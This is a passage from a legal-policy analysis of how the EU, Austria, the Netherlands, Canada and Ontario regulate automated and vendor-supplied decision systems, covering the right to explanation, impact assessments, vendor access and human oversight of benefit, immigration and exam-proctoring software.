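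The EU judges set a standard based on what the person needs to understand. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could use either to contest a decision. A company cannot avoid this duty by saying its system is too complicated.

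For a profile like CK's, the judges suggested that it might be enough to state how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the invented case of Joan Pryce, whose return-to-work score of 63 led to a refusal, the agency might write that a job recorded for last autumn added eight points and that she would have scored 55 without it. Joan would know that she had never held that job. If the agency also listed the physical limits used in the score, she could notice that her difficulty with sitting was missing. She would not need to see the model's weights to find either error.

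Such an explanation is less useful for finding faults that affect everyone. Joan could not learn from it whether eight points was a reasonable weight for a recent job, or that the vendor's March retraining had raised scores generally. An investigator would need the model and test results to find this out.

CK's conflicting scores also show that an explanation can be clear but false. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that if the real profile differed from the one CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure behind the real one. The Wiesbaden court has since been similarly demanding of SCHUFA. It found that the bureau had not explained the factors and weights behind a consumer's score of 85.96 per cent, and required the data protection authority to enforce better disclosure, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt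 consumers*.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The EU judges ruled that a member state cannot settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted.

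The vendor may therefore still be allowed to keep its material secret, but it cannot make that decision itself. In New South Wales, by contrast, nobody has to weigh a vendor's commercial disadvantage against the tenant's interests. Under the GDPR, the supervisory authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so it is harder for a company to argue that they should not see the material. If the vendor is a processor and the agency lacks the documents, the authority can demand them directly from the vendor.

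This right to an explanation applies to decisions covered by Article 22. If officials review a score so thoroughly that the decision is no longer solely automated, the claimant may lose the right, even though the score influenced the result. The claimant can still request their own data, including the score, and national law may require the agency to give reasons. The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. But an agency still has an incentive to make its human review sound as thorough as possible, because that may release it from both the ban and the duty to explain.

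### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service designed a system called AMAS to estimate a job seeker's chance of working a certain number of days within a set period. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's supreme administrative court (the Verwaltungsgerichtshof), lists ten inputs, including age group, gender, health impairment and caring responsibilities. AMAS sorts people into groups with high, medium or low chances. People in the low group could receive most kinds of support but not expensive specialist training.

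The service planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless the service had a suitable legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but pointed out that nobody outside the service could enforce them. It also argued that shorter appointments might lead advisers to accept the computed value routinely.

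The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. It treated staff's routine acceptance of the system's output as a question of whether they followed the rules, separate from whether the system was lawful. That separation is hard to maintain after the SCHUFA ruling, which depends on how recipients use a score in practice. Two weeks after that ruling, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the Federal Administrative Court's judgment, and the lower court had to reconsider the case.

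On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found in the employment service's favour. As PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes, the court distinguished AMAS from SCHUFA because of what advisers could see and do:

- They interviewed every job seeker before assessing them.
- They could read a detailed explanation of the classification and ask a colleague in their office to check its plausibility.
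- They could correct the result, and the software could not later overwrite the correction.
- Their training covered factors that AMAS ignored, such as motivation, debt and housing.

Offices also monitored corrections so that managers could intervene if an adviser always accepted the result. The court found no indication that advisers would still treat the score as decisive with these measures in place.

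These conditions are much better than those of the Polish job-centre clerks, and the interviews also gave advisers information that the software did not have. But the court was largely judging a design, because the service had never made AMAS compulsory. The Polish clerks had a similar power to reject the software's result and hardly ever used it. If the Austrian service introduces AMAS everywhere, its monitoring records will be better evidence than its training manual of whether advisers decide independently.

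The case also has limited value for decisions made with bought software, because the service had developed AMAS and could explain a classification to its own advisers. An agency that receives only a score from a vendor could not rely on the same facts.

### Dutch tax checks

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has considered an earlier stage, when software selects someone for a check. The finance ministry had asked about tools that pick out tax returns and benefit applications for manual examination. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the authority replied that any choice a system makes that has consequences for a person counts as a decision under Article 22, but that the ban applies only if the consequences are serious enough.

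An ordinary, expected tax check usually doesn't affect someone significantly, even though it makes a mistake in their return more likely to come to light. A selection that raises the risk of serious consequences may do so. If the tax administration automatically stores a risk flag or shares it for other purposes, the authority thinks the effect will quickly become significant. The administration would then need a specific law unless there is meaningful human review.

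Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that are not based on profiling. The authority gave the example of software that selects claims above a certain amount. This is profiling if the software selects them because large claims are often wrong, since that applies a general assumption to an individual, but not if it selects them because a different legal rate starts at that amount. A system that flags 1 per cent of applicants as risky has also profiled the other 99 per cent, by classing them as low risk.

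The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says human review counts only if the official knows how the selection process works and understands how it shapes the final decision. A vendor's secrecy could therefore weaken the legal position of the agency using the software, because an official who doesn't know why the tool selected someone cannot properly judge whether the selection was right, even with the authority to reject it.

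The authority had not investigated the tools when it gave this advice. In 2025 it asked the tax administration about them and set out the worrying answers in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The administration used more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented justification. Some had no human review, or the administration did not know whether they had any. The authority acknowledged that the law does not always require human review, but an agency that doesn't know whether review takes place cannot show that it is meaningful.

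The authority urgently asked the administration for a plan, due by 1 December 2025, to test whether the tools comply with the law, but did not order it to stop using them. The authority said it would publish its assessment of the plan and monitor the work.

### How authorities would test human review

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published general guidance on human review in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. The call workers in Allegheny County did this.

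The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, addressed the same problem that September in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It adopts four conditions from earlier research: reviewers need a technical means of intervening, relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. To illustrate the last condition, the EDPS gives the example of Robodebt staff, who had little reason to protect the people receiving debt notices because their targets rewarded the number of notices they processed.

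The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a system operates autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the "draws strongly" test, but it is practical advice, and the EDPS says it is not interpreting the law.

It also warns, as Green does, that explanations can mislead reviewers. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, a wrong treatment recommendation misled them more when it came with an easily understood explanation. An explanation that helps Joan contest a refusal might therefore make her caseworker more confident that the refusal was right. Joan can check the explanation against what she knows, such as which job she held last autumn, but the caseworker may know only what the system displays.

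The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this advice into points an institution can check. Reviewers should have a maximum workload and be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. More than one person should independently check high-stakes decisions. Institutions should regularly insert simulated errors, where this is safe, record how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, and test how reviewers decide without the software. They should not deploy a system that needs frequent correction to avoid harm.

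The checklist suggests measuring performance by the share of errors detected and the frequency of overrides, but neither figure shows how often reviewers change correct outputs.

The EDPS also wants institutions to reassess human review whenever the system changes. The checklist is for self-assessment and does not determine whether an institution complies with the law.

### A proposal to reword the article

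In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The new text would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before the change becomes law.

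The change would matter most to banks, insurers and other businesses that make contracts. A benefits agency would still generally need a law that authorises its automated decisions and protects the people affected.

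## Canada's rules for bought systems and two privacy investigations

The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making also covers software that only helps an official decide. Federal departments therefore have less room to argue about whether another company's score counts as a decision, a question European courts have had to work out. The directive tells departments to keep a right to test the software they buy. Two Canadian privacy commissioners have also investigated public bodies that relied on a vendor's AI. One was a university that used it to watch students during exams, and the other was a police force that used it to search for faces.

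### What the directive covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal spending, issued the directive in 2019 and amended it in June 2025. The directive binds departments, but vendors have to follow it only as far as their contracts require. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, explains that the Treasury Board can withhold money from a department that disobeys, but that the directive gives people no remedy against a decision. A refused applicant still has to rely on ordinary administrative law.

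According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions. The tax agency is excluded because of its own statute, and national security systems are exempt. The directive applies to systems that a department built or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that it has significantly changed since.

The directive covers a system even if an official makes the final decision. According to the guide, it applies to any system that presents a score, recommendation or summary to an officer during the process, but not to programs that only do calculations or apply clear rules from legislation, such as a minimum age. A fixed-rule program like Spain's BOSCO would therefore probably be exempt, as it would be in California.

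In Joan Pryce's invented case, the directive would cover both the return-to-work score and the medical summary. The vendor's March retraining is harder to classify if the system dates from before 2020. The guide treats an old system as new if a change in its functionality could affect the decision, so retraining that turns approvals into refusals ought to count as such a change. However, the guide exempts retraining that does not significantly affect how a system functions, and the vendor could argue that its model still does the same job.

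### How a department scores its own system

Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire and publish the result. This questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. Questions about data and the effects on people carry most of the risk points, while those about the algorithm carry at most 15. The percentage of risk points a system receives puts it in one of four levels.

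Good precautions can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 60 of the 75 precaution points, the tool takes 15 per cent off the system's risk score. A system with 95 risk points (56 per cent) would be at Level III, but the deduction would lower its score to about 81 points (48 per cent), which is Level II. The directive requires a person to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV, so a department could avoid that requirement through consultations, audit trails and privacy measures, none of which show that the software is accurate enough to decide alone.

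A department that does not know the answer to a question must also choose the option with the lowest score, which creates a problem for bought software. The rule is strict about precautions, because the department gets no credit for any it cannot confirm, but lenient about risks, because an unknown risk adds as few points as possible. Suppose a system would score 90 points, or 53 per cent, if the department knew everything about it. If the vendor refuses to answer questions worth six points, the score falls to 84, just under 50 per cent, and the system moves from Level III to Level II, so it looks safer because the vendor withheld information. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be a simple fix, and would also give departments a reason to press vendors for answers.

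In the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duties grow with the level. The 2025 amendments kept the four levels and the rule about final decisions but may have changed some details of the other duties.

| Level | Share of risk points | Who may make the final decision | Expert review before use (2023) | Approval to operate (2023) |
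|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Software | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Software | At least one expert | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | A person | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | A person | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The experts may come from universities, research organisations or government, and the 2023 version also let departments hire a company with the right specialism. The department had to publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system went into use. Peer review is the best protection against an overly favourable assessment, because the reviewers do not run the programme. But they can examine a vendor's model only if the department can give them access to it.

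Departments must also tell people, in plain language and through every channel they use to deliver the service, that software will make the decision or assist with it. Afterwards they must explain how and why they made the decision. In 2023 the lowest-impact systems needed no notice and only a general explanation on a website. For higher-impact systems, the department had to give an explanation to each person it refused.

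Mabkhout's main criticism of the rule on final decisions is that the directive does nothing to counter automation bias. A department can comply by having an official confirm every output, as the Polish job-centre clerks nearly always did. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, proposed that departments record each time a person overrides the system and use these records to find faults. The records would at least show when a department's officials never disagree with the software.

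### Access to a vendor's software

Under the 2023 text, the government reserved "the right to access and test" a bought system, including every released version of its proprietary components, when a specific audit, investigation or court case made it necessary. As Mabkhout describes the current clause, a department can test and monitor the components whenever it needs to, and audits and court proceedings are only examples of such needs. The department can also let outsiders examine and test the components. Access is subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

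The newer wording is more useful because Joan's agency could compare the February and March versions of the model without waiting for someone to sue.

The clause also has no exception for commercial disadvantage like the one in New South Wales. In Canada, the vendor's secrets affect who may see the material and what they may do with it, but the government keeps its right to look.

However, a department cannot enforce the directive against a vendor. It has to write the right of access into the contract, and if it does not, it is in much the same position as the New South Wales housing department. Under the assessment tool's instructions, officials are to ask their lawyers whether trade secrets or licence terms might limit testing, which suggests that contracts do not always match the directive. The right also belongs to the government, so Joan could not use it herself.

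A copy of the software is better still, because a department that has one cannot answer an information request by saying that only the vendor does. The 2023 text required the department to hold vendors' components, and the 2024 draft would have departments obtain and safeguard all released versions of every component, proprietary or not. But Joan's vendor rents its language model from another company and has no copy to deliver.

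### Thirty-two published assessments

In November 2025 the Government of Canada published its first register of AI systems. It covers 42 institutions and more than 400 systems that they are exploring, developing or using, according to *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Each entry lists the system's purpose and whether the institution or a vendor built it. The announcement does not mention test results or the vendor's own suppliers, which a reader would need to trace the supply chain further.

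By contrast, Mabkhout found only 32 impact assessments on the government's website in 2026, and she concludes that the directive has had a fairly limited effect so far. The comparison gives some reason to suspect non-compliance, but 32 out of 400 is not a compliance rate, because the register includes experiments and office tools that the directive does not cover, as well as systems that departments have not yet put into use. To calculate a real rate, someone would have to pick out the systems in the register that help make decisions about people and fall within the directive's dates.

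Some departments may also have had time left to comply. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems. This deadline would not excuse a missing assessment for a new system, because the directive has required one since its first version.

The register is at least a better starting point for such a check than California's first inventory, which relied on what agencies chose to report. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* explains that officials compiled the register from existing records, including published assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to access to information requests. It could therefore include a system whose department never published an assessment. From January to March 2026, the government consulted the public on improving the register, and it planned to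 report the results that autumn, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

### Chinook and the officer who decides

Canada's immigration department uses a tool called Chinook when processing applications. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from the main case system in a more convenient form. The department says that Chinook does not use AI for decisions and does not make or recommend them.

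Under the scope guide, the directive can cover a tool even when an officer makes the decision, so the department cannot exclude Chinook on that ground alone. It must also rely on the claim that Chinook only displays information. The guide is less clear on this point. It includes systems that summarise a client's information for an officer or combine it from several sources, but it also requires a system to assist or replace human judgement. A spreadsheet that shows the same facts in neater columns arguably does neither, but one that leaves out part of the file or marks some applications for extra attention can affect what the officer thinks of them. Even then, the directive would apply only if the department acquired Chinook, or significantly changed it, after April 2020.

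If the directive covers Chinook, the department must notify applicants and publish an impact assessment. If it doesn't, an applicant who suspects that the software influenced a refusal has to find the evidence and take it to court.

Applicants have mostly failed in the Federal Court. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant who had been refused a work permit argued that the decision relied on AI because the officer had used Chinook. BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* reproduces the reasons of Justice Brown, who found that an officer had made the decision. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which is more than the immigration department admits about Chinook. But in his view the court had to ask whether the decision was reasonable on the record, regardless of any use of AI. Fasken's *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023) described the ruling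 as affirming AI's assistance in administrative decisions.

This approach has a good reason behind it, because almost every official uses software, and a court that set aside a refusal merely because the officer used a spreadsheet would be sending sound decisions back to be made again. But a record can look complete even when the officer never saw all of it. If Chinook had hidden a bank statement, the officer might have written only that the applicant's finances were insufficient, and the judge might take this for an ordinary judgement about the evidence.

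A record of what the officer saw on the screen would settle the question, but an earlier case shows why one may be unavailable. In *Ocran v Canada* (2022), the department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets or put them in the court record, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*. The court dismissed the case on other grounds and did not decide that issue.

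Later rulings have not helped applicants much. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes one in which the court dismissed an applicant's concerns about Chinook as speculation without "clear evidence". The judge relied on *Haghshenas* and three other 2023 cases, which held that using the tool is not in itself a reason to presume a problem. *Mehrara v Canada* (2024) addressed how much applicants may learn about the use of such software, and Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the answer as "not much at all". Under these rulings, applicants must prove what the tool did but have little right to find out. The department could solve most of this problem by saving each officer's view of the file with the decision.

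### How McMaster's exam software flagged students

The federal directive does not apply to universities. When a student complained in January 2021 about exam software at McMaster University in Ontario, the province's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, had to rely on a general law about personal information. *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, 2024) contains her findings.

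McMaster bought two programs from the company Respondus in 2020, when the pandemic closed its exam halls. LockDown Browser stops students from opening other programs or web pages during an exam and collects little information about them. Respondus Monitor records each student through a webcam. Its AI analyses facial expression, posture, direction of gaze and speech, and compares the results with data from other recordings, including those of students taking the same exam. It then gives the instructor a list of suspicious events and a suggested priority for reviewing the session.

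The instructor reads the flags and talks to the student if there is a concern. To watch the recording, the instructor needs permission from the university's Academic Integrity Office. The university can charge the student with misconduct only after this. Kosseim considered this an appropriate level of human oversight.

It does prevent a flag from automatically becoming an accusation, and the conversation lets a student explain that they were looking away to think. But the instructor starts with the software's list and may never see the recording, although the university told students in its guidance that an instructor would review the recording of a flagged exam. Between 2020 and the investigation, McMaster knew of only two cases in which someone had reviewed a recording as part of an inquiry, and it charged both students. The report does not give the number of flags Monitor raised, so instructors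 may have cleared up hundreds of false alarms by talking to students, or they may have ignored most of the flags.

The false alarms may affect some students more than others. Kosseim cited research suggesting that such software flags people with darker skin more often, and warned that some disabilities cause movements the software could mistake for cheating. Respondus's own study found more errors for the darkest skin tones in poor light. McMaster arranged for 34 students with registered accommodations to be supervised by a person over Zoom instead of by the software in 2020–21, and did the same for 32 the following year.

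### Was the recording necessary?

Ontario's law lets a university collect personal information if necessary to administer a lawful activity. Under a 2007 appeal court ruling, information that is merely helpful does not qualify, and an institution that can achieve its purpose another way must do so. Kosseim accepted that holding exams online was lawful, even after the pandemic, and that Monitor needed its recordings and biometric data to work. She therefore found the collection lawful.

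This part of Kosseim's reasoning is weak. If a tool's design defines what data is necessary, the test will rarely exclude a surveillance tool, because any such tool needs the data it was designed to analyse. On a stricter reading, the question would be whether McMaster needed the tool, given that students could by then sit exams in a hall with a human supervisor. Kosseim came close to this question when she recommended letting all students choose an in-person exam. She also rejected McMaster's claim that it could use online proctoring "irrespective of necessity".

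She found three breaches of the law elsewhere. McMaster had scattered its explanation of the data collection over several web pages, so students could not easily learn all the purposes. The university had also let Respondus use students' recordings for the company's own benefit. Its contract with Respondus and its oversight of the company did not do enough to keep students' information private and secure.

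### What the contract let Respondus do

McMaster had signed a licence for LockDown Browser that listed Monitor as an optional service. It produced no separate agreement for Monitor, although Monitor made up most of the fees. Kosseim concluded that Respondus's standard online terms had taken effect when the university started using the service. The university had been more careful in its preparation, running a pilot and a privacy assessment first.

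The standard terms did give the university some protection. The university kept ownership of its data and could send Respondus audit questions once a year. Respondus had to report security breaches, delete data on request and take responsibility for the company that hosted its servers.

But the terms also let Respondus take random samples of the recordings to improve its product and share them with outside researchers. The company removed names, courses and grades, and treated the samples as anonymous. Kosseim disagreed, because a recording of someone's face and voice can identify them even without a name. Students would not expect their university to let a company use exam recordings to improve a commercial product, and they had no way to refuse.

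Respondus's chief executive and chief scientist had written that the company used no data from the European Union, California or certain other regions for research or product improvement, so it could evidently have run the service in Ontario without using students' data this way. Ontario's students had less protection because nobody had demanded it for them. McMaster could have asked for the European terms, and Kosseim's first remedy was much the same.

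She recommended that the university get a written promise from Respondus to stop using recordings this way without students' consent, and stop using Monitor if the company did not promptly agree. Her other recommendations included:

- deletion of McMaster's data at least once a year, with confirmation from Respondus;
- prompt notice if authorities compel Respondus to hand over a student's information;
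- an informal way for students to challenge a flag and have it removed before a misconduct case begins;
- closer scrutiny of how Respondus developed the software and whether it obtained its training data lawfully;
- a duty on McMaster and Respondus to tell each other about biased results or other faults.

McMaster also agreed to use the federal government's impact assessment, although the directive does not bind the university. The assessment includes questions about a system's algorithm and data, and Kosseim could not tell whether McMaster had ever asked the company about Monitor's. If McMaster still doesn't know the answers, the assessment's instruction to score unknown risks as low will weaken the scrutiny she wanted.

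Kosseim could not fill this gap herself, because Respondus is a private company outside her jurisdiction. Her description of Monitor lists the signals it uses, but not how much weight each one carries or how often the software is wrong. She could hold the university responsible for relying on the software, and wrote that institutions should not accept a "black box" they cannot explain.

### Clearview AI and the police

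Respondus collected data because McMaster had hired it to watch exams, whereas the facial recognition company Clearview AI had built its database before the police became a customer. According to Canadian Lawyer's *AI on trial*, Clearview had copied billions of images from the internet. Its customers, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, could upload a photo of an unknown person to look for matches. Clearview withdrew from Canada in 2020.

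Canadian privacy commissioners found in February 2021 that Clearview had collected these images unlawfully because it had not asked the people in them for consent. That June, the federal privacy commissioner, Daniel Therrien, found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions, by collecting personal information from Clearview. In his view, an institution cannot lawfully collect information from a company that collected it unlawfully.

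The RCMP disagreed, arguing that the Act does not expressly require an institution to check whether a private partner has a legal basis for collecting personal information, and that such a duty would be unreasonable. But it agreed to carry out the commissioner's recommendations. Therrien asked Parliament to write the duty into the Act to remove any doubt.

The RCMP had a reasonable case on the wording of the law, and Therrien partly conceded it in his request to Parliament. But his position is stronger on the law's purpose. If an agency could buy whatever a company had gathered unlawfully, it could avoid the limits on its own collection. A vendor's database is more useful to the police when it covers more people, but letting them buy access to it also does more harm.

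It is harder to say how much checking an agency can be expected to do. Clearview's method was easy to understand, and a police force could have asked whether anyone had consented. A benefits agency that buys work histories, like the one in Joan's case, might face a supplier that got them from twenty other companies. The agency could reasonably ask for the supplier's legal basis and a sample of its source agreements, but it could not trace every record. Even experts may disagree. According to Canadian Lawyer, rulings about Clearview in British Columbia and Alberta contrast with each other. An agency that made proper inquiries and had a reasonable legal opinion would be in a much better position than one that did not ask.

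The current directive does not settle the dispute. Its scope guide includes facial recognition that picks out people for additional scrutiny, so a department that bought such a tool today would probably have to assess it. The department must also confirm that the system's training and input data comply with the Privacy Act, but the RCMP contested whether that Act makes it responsible for a vendor's earlier collection of data.

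### What the two commissioners can order

The federal commissioner can compel witnesses and documents when investigating a federal institution under the Privacy Act, but can only recommend changes afterward. The RCMP could therefore reject Therrien's reading of the law and choose which of his recommendations to follow. It accepted them partly because of publicity, and perhaps also because Clearview had already left Canada.

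Kosseim also ended her McMaster report with recommendations, and asked the university to report back within six months. Ontario has since strengthened her office through amendments to the province's access and privacy law, which took effect on 1 July 2025. The commissioner can now review how an institution handles personal information, require it to produce evidence, and order it to change or stop a practice. Blakes (2025), a law firm, advised both public institutions and their service providers to prepare for the amendments.

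If a similar complaint arrived today, the commissioner could order a university to stop giving students' recordings to its vendor for product development. The order would bind only the university, but a vendor that wanted to keep its Ontario customers would have to change its terms. The new power would be less useful for finding out how an algorithm works, because the commissioner still depends on what the university asked for when it bought the software.

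A comparable federal power would need an Act of Parliament. In the summer of 2025, the law firm Blakes was still discussing what to expect from the new Parliament on privacy reform.

In September, the office of the current federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, announced advice on assessing a service provider before working with it and invited comments until 4 December (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada releases guidance for businesses*, 2026). Under the guidance, organisations are responsible for information a third party collects on their behalf. But the guidance is for businesses under Canada's private-sector privacy law, so it creates no duty for the RCMP or any other federal department. Its reference to collection on an organisation's behalf also fits Respondus better than a company like Clearview, which gathers its data before looking for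 customers.

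## The EU AI Act's duties for suppliers, agencies and human overseers

Canada's directive binds vendors only through their contracts with departments. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties directly on vendors, their suppliers and the agencies that buy from them. Most of the duties for government decision systems were due to start in August 2026, but a few days beforehand the EU postponed them until December 2027.

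### Which duties apply now

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. When an agency buys software, the vendor is normally the provider and the agency is the deployer. The strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

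The current dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act on 27 July.

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices; training of staff who use AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Enforcement by national authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
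| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 |

National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. They already have powers, but Data Protection Report (2026) points out that enforcement can start only once a member state has set up its authority.

The public register of systems and the right to an explanation are in other parts of the Act, so the postponement does not formally cover them. But both will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules that define "high-risk" are among those postponed.

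The 2030 date could matter more to benefit claimants. If the agency in Joan Pryce's invented case were in the EU and its vendor had first sold the scoring system in 2026, the agency and the vendor would have until August 2030 to comply, unless the vendor significantly changed the design. Another agency could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 and have the same deadline, because the deadline depends on when the system was first sold. This gives vendors a reason to release products before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes.

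The training duty already applies, but the amendments weakened it. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support such knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Is the system covered?

Joan's return-to-work score comes from a model that the vendor trained on old claims, so it counts as AI. A program that only carries out rules written by people generally does not, so Spain's BOSCO and Michigan's fraud logic trees probably wouldn't count. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) think in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that even SCHUFA's credit scoring is unlikely to qualify. The boundary isn't entirely clear, since the amendments list "expert systems" among the types of AI that official assessors may be qualified to examine.

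A vendor can also decide that a listed product is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. No authority checks that decision beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap here, because officials may rely too heavily on software that is only meant to support them. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so Joan's score would remain high-risk. A vendor that sold only the tool for summarising her medical file might try to use the exception.

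### What the vendor must write down

The vendor has to produce two sets of documents. The first is the technical documentation required by Article 11, which describes how the system works, how the vendor built and tested it, and how accurate it should be, including for particular groups. It is meant for the authorities and official assessors, and the agency has no general right to see it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

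Article 13 requires the vendor to give the agency instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also help the agency interpret the output. American cities often failed to get this information from vendors. A vendor that left out its accuracy figures would break the Act. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so an official would still have to judge whether 85 per cent was good enough.

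The instructions must also describe changes that the vendor planned when it first assessed the system. Joan's agency might learn from them that the vendor retrains its model every spring. The Act does not expressly require the vendor to warn the agency before each retraining or to compare the old and new scores, so the agency would still need a notice clause in its contract.

### Agreements with component suppliers

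Joan's vendor depends on another company's language model. The Act's *Article 25* (European Commission) requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this duty covers suppliers of tools, services and components, including models. The 2026 amendments expressly named AI models and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a large company's worldwide turnover.

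This should help vendors like those that could not fully answer American cities' FactSheets. It helps the agency less, since the agency is not a party to the agreement and has no right under this article to read it. The two companies also decide what information is "necessary", and a small vendor may have to accept a large AI company's interpretation. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

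Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement. This is sensible because a system may use dozens of free modules, and their authors could hardly negotiate with every company that downloads them. Recital 89 encourages, but does not require, these authors to publish documentation such as model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits.

The exception does not cover general-purpose AI models. A vendor that downloads an open language model therefore seems to need a written agreement with a developer it has never dealt with. The article sets out no way for the vendor to get one.

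### How an agency becomes the provider

An agency takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Setting the threshold for Joan's score at 55 instead of 60 would probably not count as a substantial modification if the vendor's instructions allowed customers to choose the threshold. Retraining the model on the agency's own claims might well count as one.

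An agency can easily take the third route by accident. Suppose it buys a general chatbot for drafting letters, and managers later tell staff to ask the chatbot whether claimants qualify for a benefit. The agency would then become the provider of a high-risk system, and would have to document the system, manage its risks and assess whether it complies with the Act.

The chatbot company would have to help by supplying documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving the agency access for testing. But it would not have to help if it had "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. The agency would then have all the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

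The opt-out is fair to the AI company, which cannot prepare documents for every use a customer might find. It should also discourage agencies from using a chatbot in this way, but it won't help if managers do not know that caseworkers are using one through a free account.

### Designing and staffing human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* treats oversight first as a matter of design. The vendor must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must identify any measures that the agency should take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

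- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend it if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency may organise its own resources, and the Act sets no maximum caseload. A job centre could therefore give its clerks training and a reject button but still allow them too little time to read the files, as happened in Poland.

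The Act requires the vendor to test its system, but it does not require the vendor or the agency to prove that overseers correct errors. Nobody has to measure how many wrong outputs the caseworkers catch or how many correct ones they wrongly change. The closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislation can waive even this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

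Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for such a test. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not stop professionals from following a biased model. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that vendors will only add a notice about automation bias to their instructions. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and the measures must therefore reduce over-reliance.

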